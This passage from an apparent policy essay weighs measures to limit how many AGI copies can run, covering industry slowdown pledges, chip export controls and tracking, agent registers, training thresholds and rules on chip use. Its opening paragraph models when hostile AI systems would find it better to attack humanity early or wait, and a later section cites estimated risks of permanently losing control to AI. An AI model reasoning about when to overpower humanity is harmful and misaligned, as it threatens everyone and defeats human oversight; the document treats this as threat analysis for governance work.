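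Hostile systems with incompatible aims would have reason to fear each other, which affects when they would attack. Suppose one has a 1% chance of overpowering humanity now, and would then have to defeat every other hostile system, each as strong as itself. If its chance against humanity doubles each year while the number of hostile systems grows by half, its overall prospects improve by a third each year, so it does better to wait. If its chance grows by half while the number of systems doubles, its prospects fall by a quarter each year, so it does better to attack immediately. Many rivals could therefore lead to early attacks that mostly fail, which would be harmful but would also warn people. This assumes that the systems have fixed aims, plan strategically and can't bargain with one another.

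A single project would avoid the race but would have no competitor to limit its power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging Western efforts would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but calls this very uncertain. Forethought would rather work on safeguards that help whether or not the projects merge. That seems sensible, since the effect of merging depends on an unknown containment rate and on how the single project would be governed.

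### Joint calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI disclosed soon afterwards that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown.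 Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had put off its listing while it worked on safety.

The companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Under dates set in December, they are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published commitments cover monitoring and internal controls but don't limit the number of copies.

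On 30 November the leading developers called for restraint again, with more specific proposals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants Congress to require independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could go past these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Congress had passed no new law on the matter since September.

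Public endorsements require little sacrifice, so the delays and pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves are stronger evidence of restraint. But these were short, and Anthropic is trialling a wait of only 14 days before it uses new models. Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone, and the gap suggests how much competition limits what one company will do alone, although a voluntary trial might have started small anyway.

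David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models can't. He is right about fixed costs, and a rule could exempt small models for that reason. But the exemption would also cover small models that people can download and retrain without safeguards.

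### Export controls and chip tracking

US export controls already affect who can run large numbers of copies. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre may need a licence even to supply these companies with computing power from chips it already has. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but is not law, would let the department license remote access to such chips directly.

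Three further bills are close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach them to the annual defence bill. According to Kasanmascheff, the original House text of the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving some chip exports, so that Congress could stop them. The Match Act targets sales of chip-making equipment to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

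The Chip Security Act allows several methods of tracking chips, including inspections, statements by the buyer and location signals from the chip. A signal can't travel faster than light, so if a chip answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. An industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told a congressman that the company could meet the requirements, but put nothing in writing.

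The March 2026 text has several gaps. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a single method would satisfy it, that inspections must be "periodic" but can be announced in advance, and that the government would have a year to introduce the requirement. The text also covers only chips in foreign countries, while most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so this tracking would miss most of the chips that could run an AGI.

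Export controls mainly change where copies run, since a chip that goes to Texas instead of Shanghai can run just as many. The controls lower the world total only if they reduce chip production, as limits on chip-making equipment might, or leave chips idle.

### Chip reports, identity checks and agent registers

A government that wanted to know how many copies could run would need reports of large chip holdings. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The reports would have to cover who uses the chips as well as who owns them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips and would barely appear on a list of owners. Even a complete list would give only an upper limit on the number of copies, because it wouldn't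 show whether the chips were training models, running agents or recommending videos.

Identity checks on cloud customers would help show who was using rented chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models with potentially dangerous abilities. A customer who only ran copies of an existing model would not have triggered a report. Such checks also miss domestic customers, companies with their own chips, and groups that split their use among many accounts or resellers.

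An identifier for agents would work more like a number plate. The provider would attach a code to each agent's requests, and websites or banks could refuse requests without one. The code would let them trace a harmful agent to the person or company responsible, who could then shut it down. The European Union's AI Act already provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't list individual copies of a system. A register of individual agents would miss some, as any count would, especially those that people run privately from downloaded weights. Those agents might be unable to use a bank, but they could still write software or look for weaknesses in other computers.

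### Why training thresholds don't limit copies

Many rules apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. These thresholds identify models that deserve closer attention, but a model's training computation stays the same however many copies of it are later run. At ten copies per H100-equivalent, the same model could run as 10,000 copies on 1,000 chips or as 160 million on all the chips in operation at the end of 2025.

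A strict limit on training could even increase the number of copies. Developers might train a smaller model on more data to stay under the limit, and each chip can run more copies of a smaller model. A ban on new training would also free the training chips to run existing models. But developers might make up for weaker training by using more computation on each task, which would reduce the number of copies.

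Thresholds also go out of date, because the computation needed to reach a dangerous level of ability falls as methods improve. Anthropic has therefore proposed eventually moving to thresholds based on capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those would identify dangerous models better, but they would still not limit how many copies of each may run. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal for minimum federal safeguards on powerful models, also addresses models rather than the number of copies.

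### Rules on how developers use their chips

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on the use of chips both during and after training. In one option, a developer would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors inside the company would check these percentages. The developer also couldn't buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on customers' data, since customers might otherwise do its research for it.

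The rule would probably raise the total number of copies. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, so a 70% minimum would allow about 40% more customer copies on the same chips. But the share of computing power left for making AI more capable would fall from as much as half to 5%. The rule is therefore a much better answer to worries about rapid self-improvement than to worries about the number of copies.

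Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. They could still run as many copies of such a model as their chips allowed.

AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors judging each company. In its example, three companies are each allowed an average risk of 1% a month of permanently losing control to AI. Over 18 months this adds up to about 42%, which AI Futures Project considers an improvement on 75% with no slowdown. With six companies, each would have to stay near 0.5% a month to keep the same total. This option deals with rivalry directly, but it relies on assessors to measure very small monthly risks, which nobody yet knows how to do.

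None of these proposals caps the number of copies. A government could set a cap by limiting the chips on which a developer may run a model. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation for a given task about threefold a year, the limit would have to fall by two thirds each year to hold the amount of work constant. It also would not cover copies that other people download and run. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model matches what closed models could do six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a limit on developers alone might control a given ability for less than a year.

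A separate limit for each developer would also let the total grow with every new entrant. To prevent this, the government would have to set one total and divide it among the developers, perhaps with permits they could trade, as some countries do for carbon emissions. A developer with an especially productive AGI could then buy its rivals' permits, which would concentrate the copies in one company.
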